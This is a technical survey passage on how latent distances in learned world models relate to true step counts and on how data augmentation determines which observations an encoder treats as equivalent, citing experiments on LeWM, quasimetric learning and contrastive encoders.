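### A distance that depends on direction

In a deterministic environment, let d*(s, g) be the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from s to g, or infinity if no sequence of actions does. When outcomes are random, the usual counterpart is the hitting time, the expected number of steps until the agent first reaches g.

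*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that d* is a quasimetric, like the successor distance. It obeys the triangle inequality, but the distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back. A ball may roll off a table in one step, while a robot needs 20 steps to put it back. After passing through a one-way door, an agent may have no way back. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so no Euclidean latent distance can equal d* in such an environment.

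Whether a latent distance is symmetric can affect an agent's safety. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a symmetric distance limits how much an irreversible outcome can count against a plan, however long the episode is. A planner may then choose a risky short route over a safe longer one. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares a model trained with a directed distance to the same model trained with a symmetric one. On the most distant goals, 33% of the symmetric version's trials in the Cup task and 7% in the Cliff task ended in an irreversible event, compared with none of the directed version's. In a pendulum task, the two did about equally badly, at 20% and 22%.

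Even when the agent can undo every action, Euclidean distances may not be able to match the step counts exactly. Suppose three corridors, each one step long, meet at a junction. Their far ends are one step from the junction and two steps from each other. To match these distances in Euclidean space, the junction must be the midpoint between the first end and the second, and also between the first and the third. This puts the second and third ends at the same point, although they are two steps apart. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites a general theorem from 1935 that rules out an exact match for many finite sets of distances, whatever the dimension of the Euclidean space.

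Squared distances can match step counts in more cases. If the three corridors point along perpendicular axes, the squared distances are 1 and 2, which match the step counts exactly. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) uses the related fact that some encoder always makes squared Euclidean distance proportional to commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back. But commute time is not always proportional to the length of the shortest route. In a ring of four rooms, a random walk takes 6 steps on average to visit a neighbouring room and return, and 8 for the opposite room, whereas the shortest round trips take 2 and 4.

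Reichlin and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, an agent doesn't need exact step counts if, for every goal, states fewer steps away are also closer in latent space.

### What LeWM's latent distance tracks

LeWM's distance meets this condition only very near the goal. You et al. placed the dot in TwoRoom at each of 1,882 grid positions, encoded the images, and compared the latent distance to a goal with the length of the shortest path through the door. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both distances rank the positions in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For one goal they examined closely, the correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole arena. A trial counts as a success once the dot is within 16 pixels, so for this goal the distance was reliable only where the agent had already succeeded.

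Further from the goal, some regions had a lower latent distance than their surroundings, and the planner got stuck in them. In three failures that You and colleagues mapped, the dot ended between 83 and 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest path.

When a simulator replaced LeWM's predictor, so that every prediction was exact, success on goals 75 steps away fell from 24% to 19%. With goals 25 steps away, the planner failed 16 of 100 trials with exact predictions but solved 11 of those 16 with LeWM's own predictor. In those trials, the latent distance first rises as the dot moves straight towards the goal. The predictor's errors may sometimes have hidden that rise.

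Singh found a correlation of 0.43 between latent distance and straight-line distance across 7,140 pairs of positions in the arena. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart. It then levelled off, and beyond about 120 units it fell, reaching 19.9 for the most distant pairs. A planner that minimises latent distance can therefore reduce it by moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failures on distant goals, the dot finished further from the goal than it started.

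Singh repeated the measurement on four checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights). Three came from Singh's reproduction of LeWM and one from Maes and colleagues. The fourth column shows how much the latent distance changes between 80 and 300 units.

| Checkpoint | One-step prediction error | Spearman correlation with true distance | Change from 80 to 300 units | Success, goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
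| Reproduction, run 2 | 0.829 | 0.87 | +38.6% | 80% |
| Reproduction, run 0 | not reported | 0.85 | +34.9% | 66% |
| Reproduction, phase 2 | 0.116 | 0.45 | −3.3% | 26% |
| Released LeWM weights | 0.410 | 0.42 | −2.2% | 14% |

The four checkpoints rank in the same order by success as by correlation, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. The table doesn't support Singh's other claim, that success falls as predictions become more accurate, because the most accurate checkpoint is not the worst planner. The two better planners also used a shorter history of frames, narrower action inputs and different pixel scaling, so it is unclear why they succeeded more often.

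### Missing information or the wrong distance

A planner could fail in this way because the encoder discarded the dot's position, or because the latents contain the position but the Euclidean distance between them reflects it poorly.

In TwoRoom, the evidence favours the second explanation. Singh fitted a linear formula that recovered the position from the phase 2 latents with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits LeWM's squared latent distance into the part that such a formula uses and the remainder. The position part made up only 0.5 to 0.7% of the total. Planning with that part alone raised the success rate from 1.7% to 90.8%, while planning with the remainder left it at 1.7%.

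SIGReg should produce a share roughly this small. If all 192 latent directions contributed equally, the two that encode position would account for 2/192, or about 1%, of the squared distance.

You et al. describe the same problem geometrically, suggesting that the latents lie near a curved surface. Over short distances the surface is nearly flat, so Euclidean distance works, but further along the surface can bend back towards the goal. The two accounts are compatible, because the nonlinear functions of position in the other 190 directions curve the surface.

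Their remedy is to measure distance along the surface with a graph, without retraining LeWM:

1. Encode 5,000 frames from the training recordings, each from a different episode.
2. Join two latents if each is among the 15 nearest neighbours of the other, and give the link their Euclidean distance as its length.
3. Compute the shortest path between every pair of latents in the graph.
4. During planning, attach the goal and each predicted latent to their four nearest points in the graph, and use the length of the shortest path between them as the cost.

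If a predicted latent is in the goal's immediate neighbourhood, the cost is its Euclidean distance to the goal. The table gives success rates as percentages. The farthest goals are 75 recorded steps away in TwoRoom and 100 in the other tasks.

| Task | 25 steps, Euclidean | 25 steps, graph | Farthest, Euclidean | Farthest, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4 | 99.8 | 27.3 | 94.6 |
| Reacher | 99.6 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 100 |
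| OGBench-Cube | 47.6 | 57.9 | 34.8 | 50.6 |
| PushT | 90.6 | 91.2 | 12.8 | 27.9 |

To check that the paths caused the gain, You and colleagues kept the graph's points but replaced the path lengths between them with Euclidean distances. Success on the farthest TwoRoom goals dropped to 41.3%. Searching four times as many action sequences with the original cost function raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. The graph made each planning search at most 7% slower, because nearly all of the computation happens beforehand.

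On the two tasks with objects, the distance explains only part of the failure. Even with exact predictions, planning with the graph cost solved only 74% of the farthest goals in OGBench-Cube and 36% in PushT. You et al. point out that a gripper holding a cube looks almost the same as a gripper a few millimetres away from the cube, but only the first can lift it. If the encoder gives the two states nearly the same latent, changing the cost may not separate them. Contact can also be easier to break than to restore, and a graph with undirected links can't represent that difference.

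### What the graph inherits from the latents

The graph cost still uses Euclidean latent distance as the length of each link, so it does not remove the ambiguity from reparametrization. Suppose a left and a right route to the goal each take ten steps, and neighbouring latents are 1 apart along both. Another encoder might space the latents on the left route 2 apart, which would give that route a length of 20 and the right one a length of 10, though the environment is the same. When training sets local lengths by the spread of the data, as with inverse-covariance weighting, the graph cost adds up those lengths and so depends on the spread too.

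Latent distances also determine which points count as neighbours. With half as many points, the TwoRoom graph contained one link through the wall, and success on the farthest goals was 73% instead of 96%. With the standard settings, one of the nine graphs built for three separately trained LeWM models had two links through the wall. The agent solved only 16% of the trials whose shortest path used those links, compared with 96% of the other trials. In the other eight graphs, success on the farthest goals was between 93% and 98%, so local distances were usually good enough in this simple environment.

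### Regression on step counts

A more direct remedy is to train a network to predict the number of steps. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, take two states from one episode, visited at times i and j, and minimise

(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))².

The agent then uses −d as its reward, collects new episodes with the improved policy and fits d again. A person can choose the goal by picking the best of several final states. A real robot hand learned to turn a valve 180 degrees this way, using camera images and ten such choices.

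The best prediction under this loss is the average number of steps, counting only episodes that reached the second state. In an example from the paper, a risky route reaches the goal in two steps with probability p and otherwise ends in a trap, while a safe route always takes three steps. The learned distance by the risky route is 2 even if p is tiny, so an agent that only minimises this distance takes the risky route.

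Hartikainen and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the distance over the whole episode, so an agent in the trap is penalized at every step it stays there. But no recording leads from the trap to the goal, so the network has no examples of that distance and has to extrapolate. The learned distances also don't always obey the triangle inequality.

Singh applied the same idea to LeWM's frozen latents, using a small network that predicts how many frames separate two images, regardless of their order. On the phase 2 checkpoint, with goals 100 steps away, the planner succeeded in 26% of trials using latent distance, 88% using the distance between decoded positions and 98% using the learned step count.

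The learned step count performed best even though it tracked straight-line distance less closely than the distance between decoded positions did. Among pairs of positions equally far apart in a straight line, the learned step count was about 24% larger for pairs separated by the wall than for other pairs. Squared latent distance was about 4% smaller for the separated pairs, and the distance between decoded positions does not depend on the wall.

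On the released LeWM weights, the order was reversed. Decoded position reached 70% and the learned cost 34%, compared with 14% for latent distance. Singh attributes this to the predictor. The learned cost network was trained on latents of real images, but the planner applies it to predicted latents, where its error was 74% higher. Training on both kinds of latent cut the increase to 11%, and the 34% was measured after this correction. All of Singh's experiments used one environment, one training seed per checkpoint and 50 trials per comparison.

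The trajectory reachability model (TRM) of Li and colleagues is a similar network, trained on 100,000 pairs of LeWM latents. On a test with distant TwoRoom goals, it raised average success over three LeWM training runs from 7.0% to 96.7%, and randomly shuffling the step counts reduced success to zero. Pairs far apart in time were essential, since success on another test set was 97.5% when pairs came from the whole episode but only 36.7% when they were at most 50 steps apart. The gains were small outside navigation, with success rising from 88.7% to 94.0% on Reacher and from 6.7% to 11.0% on OGBench-Cube.

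A method can also learn from the order of states alone. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) started from the frozen image encoder I-JEPA, whose distances are misleading around walls, much like LeWM's. They let a planner reach goals from nearby starting points, where the original distance works, and trained a small added network to place later states of successful trips closer to the goal. They then moved the starting points further out and repeated this. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

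### Distance as a difference in actions

Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, define closeness by what the agent has to do. They first train a policy π that can reach any goal. The distance between two goals s₁ and s₂ is then how much the policy's actions differ between them, averaged over starting states s:

D(s₁, s₂) = E[KL(π(·|s, s₁) ‖ π(·|s, s₂)) + KL(π(·|s, s₂) ‖ π(·|s, s₁))].

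Finally, they train an encoder whose Euclidean distances match D. If the policy turns left at a fork in the road with probability 0.9 for one goal and 0.1 for another, that fork contributes 3.5 to the average. If the probability is 0.9 for both goals, it contributes nothing. The encoder therefore places two houses on the same road close together, and two neighbouring houses on different roads far apart.

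Houses at opposite ends of a long road can be close under D if most journeys to either start the same way, so D does not measure the number of steps between them. The method also needs a policy that already reaches goals, and training that policy requires a separate reward. Ghosh and colleagues train it with a simple reward for reaching the goal, then use the learned distance to help with goals that are hard for the policy to reach.

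### Learning the shortest route

Regression on step counts has no examples for two states that never appear in the same episode. Hilbert foundation policies (HILP), by Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, can link episodes together. Let D(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ be the distance between latents. For every recorded move from s to s′, training pushes D(s, g) towards

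1 + γ D(s′, g),

which is one step plus the discounted distance from the next state. If one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C, the distance from B to C thus helps to set the distance from A to C. The loss penalises overestimates of D more than underestimates, which favours the shortest recorded route over the average one.

Park and colleagues list three reasons why D cannot be exact: it is symmetric, Euclidean space may not fit the step counts, and the discount shrinks long distances. At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away would have distance 63, and no distance could exceed 100. They therefore train a policy to move as far as possible in any given latent direction, rather than using D directly to choose actions.

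Quasimetric networks remove the first two limits by replacing the Euclidean distance with a function that can differ by direction. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses one such function:

d(s, g) = ‖a(s) − a(g)‖ + maxₖ max(0, bₖ(s) − bₖ(g)).

The first part is symmetric. The second counts only coordinates that have to decrease on the way to the goal. In the example of the ball and the table, if the two values of a are 1 apart, and b is 19 on the floor and 0 on the table, the distance is 1 from table to floor and 20 from floor to table.

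*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train such a network without estimating the length of any route. Its method, quasimetric RL, makes d(s, g) as large as possible on average over random pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded move. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) cannot exceed the length of the shortest route made of recorded moves, and maximising pushes it up to that limit. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is tight.

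The recordings don't have to follow short routes. Wang and colleagues trained on random driving in MountainCar, a simulated task in which gravity makes going uphill harder than going down. On nine varied goals, the quasimetric version scored 85.6 out of 100 and a symmetric Euclidean version of the same method scored 73.3. On the standard goal at the top of the hill, the two versions scored about the same (95.9 and 96.1), so a test with a single goal can miss the disadvantage of a symmetric distance.

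The method assumes that moves are deterministic. Even if a move reaches the goal only one time in a hundred, a single recorded success makes the strict constraint put the goal one step away. Successor distances instead count an unreliable route as longer.

### Reachability within a budget

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RC-aux, which instead trains a small added network to predict, yes or no, whether the agent can get from one latent to another within h steps. If two states are 12 steps apart in a recording, the label is yes for h = 15 and no for h = 10. Pairs of states from different recordings are always labelled no, although some may be close. Training this network also adjusts LeWM's encoder. RC-aux also trains the model to predict several steps ahead.

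The planner still scores plans by squared latent distance, but it gives a plan a better score if the network estimates that the goal can be reached from an intermediate state in the remaining steps. The success rate on Wall, a navigation task, was 83.6%, compared with 52.8% for a LeWM trained for equally long without these additions. Success on TwoRoom rose from 88.8% to 98.0%, while PushT did not improve.

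When the planner used latent distance alone, it kept much of the gain and succeeded on Wall 74.8% of the time, so the extra training had improved the Euclidean distances themselves. Much of this improvement came from training on longer predictions, which raised success to 69.6% on its own, compared with 60.0% for training on the reachability questions alone.

### Steps in the recordings and steps in the world

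Myers and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, the common definitions of temporal distance all reduce to the minimum time to the goal. Recorded step counts equal this minimum only if the recorded agent took the shortest routes. TwoRoom's scripted policy comes close to doing so. The number of steps between two of its recorded states has a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest path between them.

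When the recorded agent often wanders, regression can rank the farther of two states as closer to the goal. Suppose state A is 5 steps from the goal, but the agent usually wandered and took 15. State B is 8 steps away, and the agent always went straight there. The network learns that B is closer. Quasimetric RL avoids this error, but no method can account for a route that includes moves missing from all the recordings. In a test of TRM in TwoRoom, the success rate was 100% when the recordings covered the doorway well and 0% when they rarely covered it.

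The designer's choice of actions also affects the number of steps to the goal. If an engineer doubles the speed of the arm but not the speed at which it can safely push a puck, errors in the arm's position take half as many steps to correct. This can change which of two states is fewer steps from the goal, even though their images stay the same.

### Few steps away and nearly as good

A latent distance that exactly matches the number of steps to the goal can still rank outcomes differently from the designer. A parcel left at the house next door is a few steps from its destination, while a parcel at the depot may be thousands of steps away. The designer may still prefer the depot, because a parcel there will be delivered tomorrow, while the neighbour may be on holiday and unable to hand the parcel over.

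When the goal is an image, the count also includes the steps needed to match everything else in the image. Suppose the goal photograph shows a puck on its target and the arm folded to one side. In state A, the puck is on its target and the arm needs 12 steps to fold. In state B, the puck is just off its target, and the arm needs 8 steps to nudge it into place and fold. B is closer to the goal by this count, so an agent that has to stop in one of these states chooses B, even though the puck is on its target only in A.

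Irreversible changes are an extreme case. If the arm scratches the table in view of the camera, no sequence of actions can reproduce the goal image, so from then on the number of steps to the goal is infinite from every state, including one with the puck on its target.

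## Data augmentation and the choice of which observations count as the same

Designers can try to stop details such as a scratch on the table from affecting the distance by training the encoder to ignore them. The usual method is data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by cropping them or altering their colours. Two altered versions of the same image then form a positive pair.

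Training brings the latents of each pair of images x and x′ together, for example by penalising ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖². If this penalty reaches zero, the two images have the same latent. Then if image A is paired with B, and B with C, all three share a latent, even if A and C are never paired. A latent-distance reward is the same for all three, so a list of augmentations is in effect a list of differences that don't change the reward.

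### What common augmentations can erase

| Augmentation | Change to the image | What it can erase | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Keeps a random part, often enlarged | Position in the frame, apparent size, objects near the edge | Colour |
| Shift | Moves the whole image | Position in the frame | Positions of objects relative to each other |
| Colour jitter | Alters hue, saturation and brightness | Colour, lighting, the state of an indicator lamp | Shape and position |
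| Masking | Covers a random patch | Presence and position of small objects | Large objects |

Shifting the image moves the puck and the table together, so the puck's distance from a mark on the table doesn't change. If the table is plain and fills the frame, there is no such mark that the encoder could use to locate the puck.

Masking has a less direct effect. When a patch hides the puck, the masked image looks the same wherever the puck was. Training matches this image with a view of the puck on the left in some pairs and on the right in others, which draws the latents of the two positions together.

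Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) found in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that the actual effects are harder to predict. They rendered images of seven kinds of object under coloured light, trained encoders with eight latents, and tested how well a formula could recover each property of the scene from the latents. The table gives R² for every property except the kind of object, for which it gives accuracy (chance is 0.14).

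| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

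Colour distortion alone removed hue from the encoding, and crops alone removed position, but position came back when the two were combined. This is probably because, with crops alone, the background colour is enough to match the two views of an image, so the encoder needs little else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call such cues shortcuts, and colour distortion removes this one. With a shortcut available, an encoder can therefore drop a property that no augmentation was meant to change, as happened here to the kind of object.

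### The red block in the tray

Suppose the goal image shows a red block in a grey tray, and each training image contains either a red block or a blue one. If colour jitter can turn any hue into any other, a chain of positive pairs connects the image of the red block in the tray to an image of the blue block in the tray. An encoder that maps both members of every positive pair to the same latent will also give these two images the same latent, so the agent gets full reward for putting the blue block in the tray.

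Weaker colour jitter does not necessarily make red and blue blocks count as the same. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses jitter that shifts hue by at most a tenth of the colour circle, which can turn red into orange but not into blue. If the data contain no blocks of intermediate colours, hue shifts alone don't connect red blocks to blue ones. But the same recipe also turns some images grey, and grey versions of the two blocks differ only in brightness, which jitter also changes.

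Xiao and colleagues measured a similar loss with rotation. They trained one encoder with standard augmentations and another with those plus rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Adding rotation reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling which way up an image was from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%). Accuracy at recognising objects fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. An agent told to stand a bottle upright would therefore do much worse with the second encoder, though a designer who checked only object recognition would hardly notice the difference.

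### Distances within the content

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also give a theory of what augmentation can identify. They divide the variables behind an image into content c, which the augmentations never change, and style s, which they may change. An unknown smooth, invertible process f turns both into an image, x = f(c, s). The encoder has as many latents as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

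E‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x)),

where x̃ is the altered image and H is the entropy, which is largest when the latents fill their range evenly.

Under the theorem, any encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies e(x) = h(c) for some invertible map h. The proof first uses Darmois's percentile construction to show that an encoder can make the first term zero and maximize the entropy at the same time, so every optimal encoder must do both. Such an encoder can't depend on style, because some altered pair would then make the first term nonzero, and it must keep all the content to fill the range evenly. The proof assumes, among other things, that every style variable has some chance of changing.

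The theorem leaves h free, and with two or more content variables, h can change which states are closest to a goal. Suppose two content variables are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one optimal encoder outputs them directly. The goal is 0.1 to the right of the centre of this square, state A is 0.25 to the right, and state B is 0.1 to the left. A is then 0.15 from the goal and B is 0.20 from it. A second encoder also rotates points about the centre, by half a turn at radius 0.1, with the angle falling smoothly to zero at radius 0.25. This swaps the goal and B but leaves A in place, so A is now 0.35 from the goal and B, still at 0.20, is closer. Both encoders are optimal, because the latents still fill the square evenly and altered versions of an image still share a latent.

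The number of latents also affects what the encoder keeps. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that with too few latents the encoder kept a mixture of the content, and with too many it used the spare ones to encode style, which raises the entropy.

### The graph of positive pairs

Whitening pins the distances down further, because the encoder then learns the features that correlate most strongly between paired images. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, describe them as the leading eigenvectors of a graph. Each state z of the world is a node, and the link between z and z′ has the weight

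π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′)),

where π is the probability that training pairs the two states and p is how common each one is. A leading eigenvector assigns a number to each node so that strongly linked nodes get similar numbers. With a spectral gap, the optimal latents are these eigenvectors, each divided by √p(z), up to a rotation. The proof doesn't cover models with a learned predictor that depends on the action, such as LeWM.

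The graph shows what happens to a position when random shifts are large. Suppose a puck is equally likely to be anywhere across an image 84 pixels wide, on a plain background, and the image wraps around at its edges. Training shifts each view independently by up to w pixels either way. The slowest features of the puck's position x are cos(2πx/84) and sin(2πx/84), and their correlation between the two views is

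[sin(2πw/84) / (2πw/84)]².

The correlation is 0.97 for shifts of up to 4 pixels, 0.41 for shifts of up to 21, and zero for shifts of up to 42, which make the puck equally likely to appear anywhere. At 0.41, the encoder still represents position if it has latents left after representing the features with higher correlations.

That feature may be one the designer wanted to exclude. Balestriero and LeCun call variation that belongs to one observation and not to the scene, such as the lighting in a photograph, nuisance. They prove that when corruptions act separately on scene and nuisance, an encoder with k latents uses at least one of them for nuisance exactly when

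β₁ > αₖ.

Here β₁ is the highest correlation that any nuisance feature keeps between the two views, and αₖ is the correlation of the k-th most persistent scene feature.

Suppose an encoder has two latents, and the arm, the puck and the lighting each switch independently between two values. After cropping, the arm's position has a correlation of 0.9 between two views of the same observation, and the puck's has 0.6. Jitter replaces the lighting with a random choice in 20% of views, so its correlation is 0.8² = 0.64. The latents then encode the arm and the lighting, the two variables with the highest correlations, and the reward ignores the puck and penalises a change of lighting. If jitter instead acts on half of the views, the lighting's correlation drops to 0.25 and the latents encode the arm and the puck. Jitter that is too weak can therefore make the encoder drop a variable that jitter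 doesn't affect.

Pairing separate observations of one scene, such as two photographs under different lamps, avoids the problem. If the nuisance is independent across the two observations, its correlation is zero and the whitened encoder leaves it out. Balestriero and LeCun call these good views and two corruptions of one observation bad views. They tested this on text, using photographs that each had five captions. When positive pairs were different captions of the same photograph, the scene explained 0.804 of the main latent directions, on a scale where 1 means no nuisance. When they were two fragments of one caption, it explained 0.655.

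The benefit for images was smaller. Balestriero and LeCun compared image encoders trained on different frames of a video clip with others trained on crops of a single frame. They scored each encoder by the share of a clip's ten nearest neighbours that it had in common with a separately trained text encoder. Using different frames raised this share from 5.9% to 6.7% with the better text encoder. Frames of one clip often have the same lighting and camera, so they are far from independent.

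The data also determine which states the positive pairs connect. Two images with the puck in different places are linked if they look identical once a patch covers the puck, and how often this happens depends on where pucks appear in the recordings. Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of this for general positive pairs, so the same augmentations can merge different states in different datasets.

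A designer who uses a ready-made encoder inherits its augmentations. DINO-WM plans with DINOv2, whose positive pairs are crops of single photographs that were not chosen with a robot's goals in mind. DINOv2's neighbourhoods agreed more with those of the video encoder trained on crops (14.4%) than with those of the one trained on frames (13.2%). However, DINO-WM keeps a separate latent for each image patch, which preserves much of the layout.

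### When a Gaussian target brings nuisance back

Good views are enough when training only whitens the latents. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, shows that they can fail when training also pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution, as SIGReg does.

The smallest example has two scenes, each with two possible appearances. Let the scenes be a puck on the left or on the right, and let the appearances be a lamp that is on or off. The lamp setting is independent in the two members of every pair, so it is pure nuisance. An encoder with one latent that ignores the lamp can output only two values, which match a bell curve poorly. Xu compares all such encoders with one that outputs four:

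| State | Latent |
|---|---|
| Puck left, lamp on | 0.1 |
| Puck left, lamp off | 1.3 |
| Puck right, lamp on | −0.1 |
| Puck right, lamp off | −1.3 |

The four values fit the Gaussian better, and with a batch of 1,024 and a weight of 0.02 on the Gaussian term, this improvement outweighs the extra prediction error. The total loss is below 0.369, while every encoder that ignores the lamp has a loss above 0.417. All the best encoders therefore respond to the lamp in at least one scene.

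Suppose the goal is the puck on the left with the lamp on. Under the four-valued encoder, which isn't necessarily the best one, switching off the lamp puts the agent 1.2 away from the goal, while moving the puck to the right puts it only 0.2 away. A reward based on latent distance is therefore higher for the wrong puck position than for the wrong lamp setting. Swapping the two latents for the right-hand position reverses this order by moving "puck right, lamp on" from 0.2 to 1.4 away, but it doesn't change the loss. Unlike a rotation, the swap changes the distances, so the objective doesn't determine them.

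Whitening doesn't rule the problem out. In a second example with 512 latents and exact whitening, two of the 513 scenes make up half of the data, so the latents of any encoder that represents only the scene are far from Gaussian. Such an encoder has a loss of 2.18, compared with 1.27 for one that represents only the nuisance. Xu proves that every optimal encoder keeps some nuisance, though the guaranteed minimum is only 0.015% of the variance.

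Both of Xu's examples use a finite list of scenes chosen to fit a Gaussian badly. Klindt and colleagues assume that the wanted variables are themselves Gaussian, in which case ignoring nuisance variables carries no penalty. Robot tasks may be closer to Xu's examples when their important variables take only a few values, such as whether a drawer is open.

### Augmentation that leaves the reward alone

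Much of the evidence on augmentation in reinforcement learning dates from 2020 and concerns agents that receive their reward from the environment. *CURL* (2020) added a contrastive loss to such an agent, using random 84-by-84-pixel crops of 100-by-100-pixel frames. It applied the same crop to all four frames in each input, which preserved the motion between them.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), Laskin, Lee and colleagues dropped the contrastive loss and trained the agent on altered images, a method called RAD. After 100,000 steps on a simulated walking task, RAD scored 504, compared with 403 for CURL and 127 for the same learning algorithm without augmentation. On a running task, the scores were 447, 299 and 130.

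Laskin and colleagues compared ten augmentations. On the walking task, random cropping was best by a wide margin. To find out why, they separated its two effects and found that moving the image helped, while hiding its edges did little. No augmentation was best everywhere, as scores from three video games show. The agents trained on 100 levels of each game and were tested on unseen levels.

| Game | No augmentation | Crop | Colour jitter | Rotation | Coloured patches |
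|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| StarPilot | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 9.7 | 22.4 |
| Jumper | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

In another game, CoinRun, the test levels had new colours and backgrounds, and augmentations that changed colours helped more than cropping. A later comparison, *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022), found no benefit from augmentation on Atari games with the learning algorithm it used.

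*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) introduced DrQ, which shifts images by up to 4 pixels and averages the agent's Q-values, its predictions of total future reward after an action, over the shifted copies. Averaging makes these estimates steadier without changing the reward. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera moves with the agent in these simulated tasks, so learning to ignore shifts gives the agent no useful information about the task. When the experimenters switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps of a running task, performance improved slightly, but an agent trained without shifts from the start failed to make consistent progress. The shifts seem to have helped mainly by preventing instability early in training, so these gains don't show that the agent's goal ignores position.

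Even here, the augmentation must not change the correct Q-values. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right, where rotating the image may not preserve the reward. But when a designer gets this wrong, they can see it in the game's own score, as when colour jitter nearly halved the score on BigFish.

When the reward is a latent distance, the augmentations used to train the encoder help determine the reward. If they train the encoder to ignore colour, an agent that puts a blue block in the tray gets a perfect reward even when the goal was a block of another colour, and its learning curve looks like success. To detect the mistake, a person would have to check the tray, or use another measure that doesn't depend on the encoder.

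Zhao and colleagues use augmentation to train the VAE behind an exploration bonus. The VAE has to reconstruct the original image from an altered one, which encourages it to ignore the alteration, and the robot's bonus depends on the resulting latents. They compared distances in a U-shaped maze, where the true distance from position a was 0.5 to b and 2.0 to c. Pixel distances were nearly equal, at 4.10 and 4.18, and an ordinary VAE placed c closer than b. Distances in their own latents were in the right order, at 1.09 and 2.26. But they turned augmentation off for this comparison, so the improvement probably came from training the VAE to predict the next latent. Their other experiments don't isolate the effect of augmentation either.

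### Weighing what remains

Xiao and colleagues avoid having to choose one list of augmentations for every task. Their encoder feeds several latent spaces. One is invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others is sensitive to one and invariant to the rest. With a space for rotation, accuracy at identifying an image's orientation rose to 65.2%, and object recognition accuracy stayed at 80.2%. With spaces for both colour and rotation, accuracy at identifying 1,010 species was 44.0%, against 36.2% for a standard encoder trained with colour jitter. A designer could use the colour-sensitive space when the goal is the red block and the fully invariant one when any block will do.

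Combining the spaces requires deciding how much each should count. Adding their squared distances weights them equally, which may not suit the task.

Under whitening, every feature the encoder keeps has variance one, so the strength of an augmentation doesn't change how much a kept feature counts toward the distance. In the example of the shifted puck, shifts of up to 4 pixels and shifts of up to 21 pixels lead to the same two latents for position, with the same distances, as long as both latents stay among the leading features. Stronger shifts can remove position from the latent space entirely.

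Some contrastive losses allow finer control over how much each feature counts. In spectral contrastive learning, which Balestriero and LeCun mention as a closely related method, the best encoder scales each feature so that its contribution to the squared distance is proportional to its correlation between views. Larger shifts would then lower the weight of position from 0.97 to 0.41, but the weight of each centimetre would still depend on how much the puck moved in the recordings.

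Suppose the designer of the red-block task has trained the encoder to ignore lighting and background but not colour. In one state, the block is just outside the tray and the arm is in place. In another, the block is in the tray and the arm is 20 cm off. Training on positive pairs that differ only in the arm's position could make the encoder ignore the arm altogether. But if the arm's position matters a little, the designer has to decide how many centimetres of arm error are as bad as one centimetre of block error, and a list of differences to ignore can't specify that number.

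## How much latent distances vary with seed, architecture and settings

Even when a training objective doesn't determine latent distances, training may still produce similar distances every time. Testing this requires training several encoders and comparing their distances, but most published experiments vary other factors instead.

For a given distance formula, the latent distance between two images depends only on the encoder. Its random seed, architecture, loss weights and training data can all change the distance. The planner's random seed, its search method and the choice of test goals affect only how often the agent succeeds with that distance. Papers on world models usually report success rates, which combine both kinds of variation.

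### Nearly optimal models with different latents

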